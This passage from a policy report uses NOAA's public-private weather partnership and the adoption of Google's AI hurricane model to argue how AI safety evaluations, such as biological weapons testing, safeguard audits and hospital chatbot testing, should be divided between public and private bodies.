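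Nobody outside NOAA can overrule the agency under this procedure. A company or farmer with a complaint about the weather service takes it to the head of the service, who looks into the facts and replies with a conclusion. The National Weather Service's *Policy Regarding Public and Private Sector Roles* also describes a review committee that is supposed to give outsiders recourse, but the committee works within NOAA. Under NOAA's (2007) administrative order, officials may choose whether to use such reviews.

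Toohey-Morales, a private forecaster, warned early on that removing clear lines between public and private roles could encourage "vast, unmitigated, and unregulated expansion" by the weather service. His association planned to ask for a more formal way of judging how new government technologies would affect firms. Private forecasters were right that the agency decides for itself whether its activities are appropriate.

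It is less clear that the agency always gains from interpreting its own policy. In 1999 the weather service had that freedom but still refused to extend its ultraviolet index to more cities, probably because companies objected. An official who answers to nobody may favour the agency or whoever complains most. An arbiter could therefore help the public as well as business.

The arbiter would not need the power to cancel a service. The advisory group could publish an opinion on a disputed case, and the agency could be required to reply in writing within, say, 60 days. Congress would still know whom to blame if a warning failed, because the agency would have made the final decision.

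### When Google's hurricane model arrived

A private laboratory recently became better than the government at part of hurricane forecasting. Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center, part of the weather service, issues an official forecast of each storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its maximum wind speed). In 2025 it used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time. Google DeepMind engineers developed one of them with scientists at the hurricane centre and Colorado State University, according to Michigan Public (2025).

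Traditional weather models need a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics. AI models are much faster because they apply patterns learned from past weather to current conditions. Most of them learn from archives that combine decades of observations from around the world, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that Google's model also learned from 45 years of tropical cyclone records.

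The 2025 results come from the hurricane centre's yearly check on its own accuracy, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

| Period and ocean | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | Google slightly better up to three days ahead | Official forecast better at 12 hours and four days; otherwise about level |
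| 2025, eastern Pacific | Google better from two to five days ahead | Official forecast among the best throughout; Google the best single model up to two days ahead |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific together | Google better by up to 30%, at five days ahead | About level |

In the eastern Pacific in 2025, Google's model beat official track forecasts that themselves set accuracy records from one to five days ahead. The official forecasts' average error at five days was about 185 km. The official forecasters could also use Google's output, which probably contributed to their accuracy.

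The 2026 figures should be given limited weight for the Atlantic, which had only one hurricane all season, according to Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*. That hurricane, Isaias, came in October, so the September figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. Google's model also did very well on Isaias, according to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

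A forecast with a lower average error is not always more useful. In September 2026 Hurricane Lowell's track shifted east towards Hawaii. Google's model had the lowest track errors for the storm, but its predictions jumped about, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An emergency manager who has to order an evacuation may reasonably prefer a forecast that is slightly less accurate but does not change direction every six hours. According to Local 10, the hurricane centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness.

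#### Which tasks moved

Building the best single model of a hurricane's track has moved to a private company, at least for now. Most other tasks have not moved:

- Public agencies still collect most of the observations and keep the long archives from which AI models learn.
- The hurricane centre still writes the official forecast, with Google's model as one of its inputs.
- It still issues the watches, about 48 hours before dangerous winds or a storm surge should arrive, and the warnings, about 36 hours before.
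- It still publishes the scores, including those that favour Google.

Forecasting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, has not clearly moved either. Cangialosi and colleagues compared official forecasts with models for storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, and found that the official forecasts predicted more of the cases.

A detailed division of labour from 2003 would have been poorly suited to this. If it had reserved hurricane modelling for the government, forecasters might have had to ignore the best track model available. If it had given companies whatever they did best, Google might now be responsible for tracks and the government for intensity, although a warning depends on both. Even "AI models" would have been too broad a category, because the European weather centre's AI model was worse at predicting intensity than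 a simple estimate from past storms until its developers introduced a correction in August 2026.

The hurricane centre instead tested each model and used the ones that helped. Government responsibility for warnings, the one boundary that held, probably made this easier. Forecasters could look at Google's predictions without anyone having to settle whether the company would answer for a missed evacuation. That boundary concerns who has a duty to act, which a better model does not change. The tasks that moved, or might move, depend on who is most capable, and that can change in a single season.

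Nothing guarantees that Google will supply its model for the long term, a weakness in the arrangement that using Box 4.3 would have revealed. NOAA has developed its own AI forecasting system, which is a sensible precaution even if Google's remains better.

### Three AI tasks as an illustration

The criteria in Box 4.3 could also help to assign AI evaluations, as the table below illustrates. No government has adopted these assignments, and the answers are judgements that a real committee might dispute. The last question, whether the provider would gain from a particular result, is not in Box 4.3.

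| Question | Testing for help with biological weapons | Checking a company's internal safeguards | Testing a hospital's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does safety require government control? | Yes | In part | Not usually, beyond ordinary health rules |
| Would restricted access to the results do harm? | Yes, if ministers could not see them | Yes, if supervisors could not see them | Not much, if the hospital has them |
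| Do private bodies want the work? | Some do | Yes | Yes |
| Is the science mature? | No | No | In part; doctors can check a summary against the notes |
| Is competition plausible? | Hardly; there are few buyers | Only weakly; there are few clients and few auditors | Yes |
| Would an interruption do serious harm? | Yes | Yes | Not if staff can work without the chatbot |
| Could the tester gain from a mild result? | Yes, if the developer pays | Yes, if the company pays | Yes, if the seller pays |

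#### Help with biological weapons

This task meets almost none of the conditions for private provision, so a public institute should carry it out and judge the results. The institute could still pay a group such as SecureBio to write the parts that need no secret information.

Evidence that the open tests predict the results of the secret ones would be a good reason to review this arrangement, because outside groups could then do more. The institute should also be reviewed if an outsider found a serious danger it had missed, or if it lost most of its biologists, because it should keep the work only while it can do it.

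#### A company's internal safeguards

The criteria count against leaving this task entirely to private auditors, because the science is young and competition is weak. But Box 4.3 is about when to end an existing public service, and no government yet has a large staff of AI auditors to disband. The practical choice is to let accredited private auditors do most of the work, have an independent body choose and pay them, and keep a public team that repeats some of their checks.

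A percentage would be a poor trigger for a review because there would be so few audits. If auditors examine six companies a year and the public team re-examines half of the audits, it makes only three checks. One serious fault that an auditor should have found would justify a review. So would a fall in the number of qualified auditors to one or two, because the independent body would then have little choice about whom to appoint.

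#### A hospital's chatbot

A private firm should test a chatbot that summarises patients' notes. The hospital should hire that firm, because the company selling the chatbot has an interest in a good report.

If the hospital later let the chatbot recommend doses of medicine, there would need to be a new decision about who tests it, even if the product kept its name. A mistake could then kill someone before a doctor noticed, so health regulators might need to take part. The choice of tester should also be reviewed if many hospitals reported the same fault, since a public institute could write one test for all of them, or if small hospitals could not afford testing.

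#### How often to reconsider

NOAA's policy provides for a review every five years, and the Federal Register's *Request for Comments on the 5-Year Review of NOAA's Policy on Partnerships* (2012) opened one in March 2012. Five-yearly reviews are much too slow for AI, and could easily have missed the change in hurricane forecasting in 2025. Google introduced its hurricane model that June, and by early November it was the season's leading model for both track and intensity, according to Local 10.

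Constant reviews would discourage firms from investing in tests that the government might take over next month. One compromise is to let events trigger a review at any time but to delay most changes of role. For example, a firm testing hospital chatbots could get two years' notice before a public institute offered the same service free. Changes should take effect immediately when a review finds that an evaluator has missed a serious danger.

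Somebody also has to decide whether a trigger has occurred. If the head of the public institute decides, the procedure will have the same fault as NOAA's, and the head may not want to find that the institute missed a danger. An AI developer should not control the decision either, because it could demand repeated reviews to wear down an evaluator it disliked. An outside panel with a legal basis, which the weather working group has had since 2017, could hear requests from anyone and publish its reasons for accepting or refusing them.

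The panel would have to seek opinions beyond those submitted to it. The weather service's rules attracted comments from farmers and pilots, who use forecasts and know when they are bad. Few members of the public will use a test for biological weapons risk, so most comments on it would probably come from developers and evaluators.
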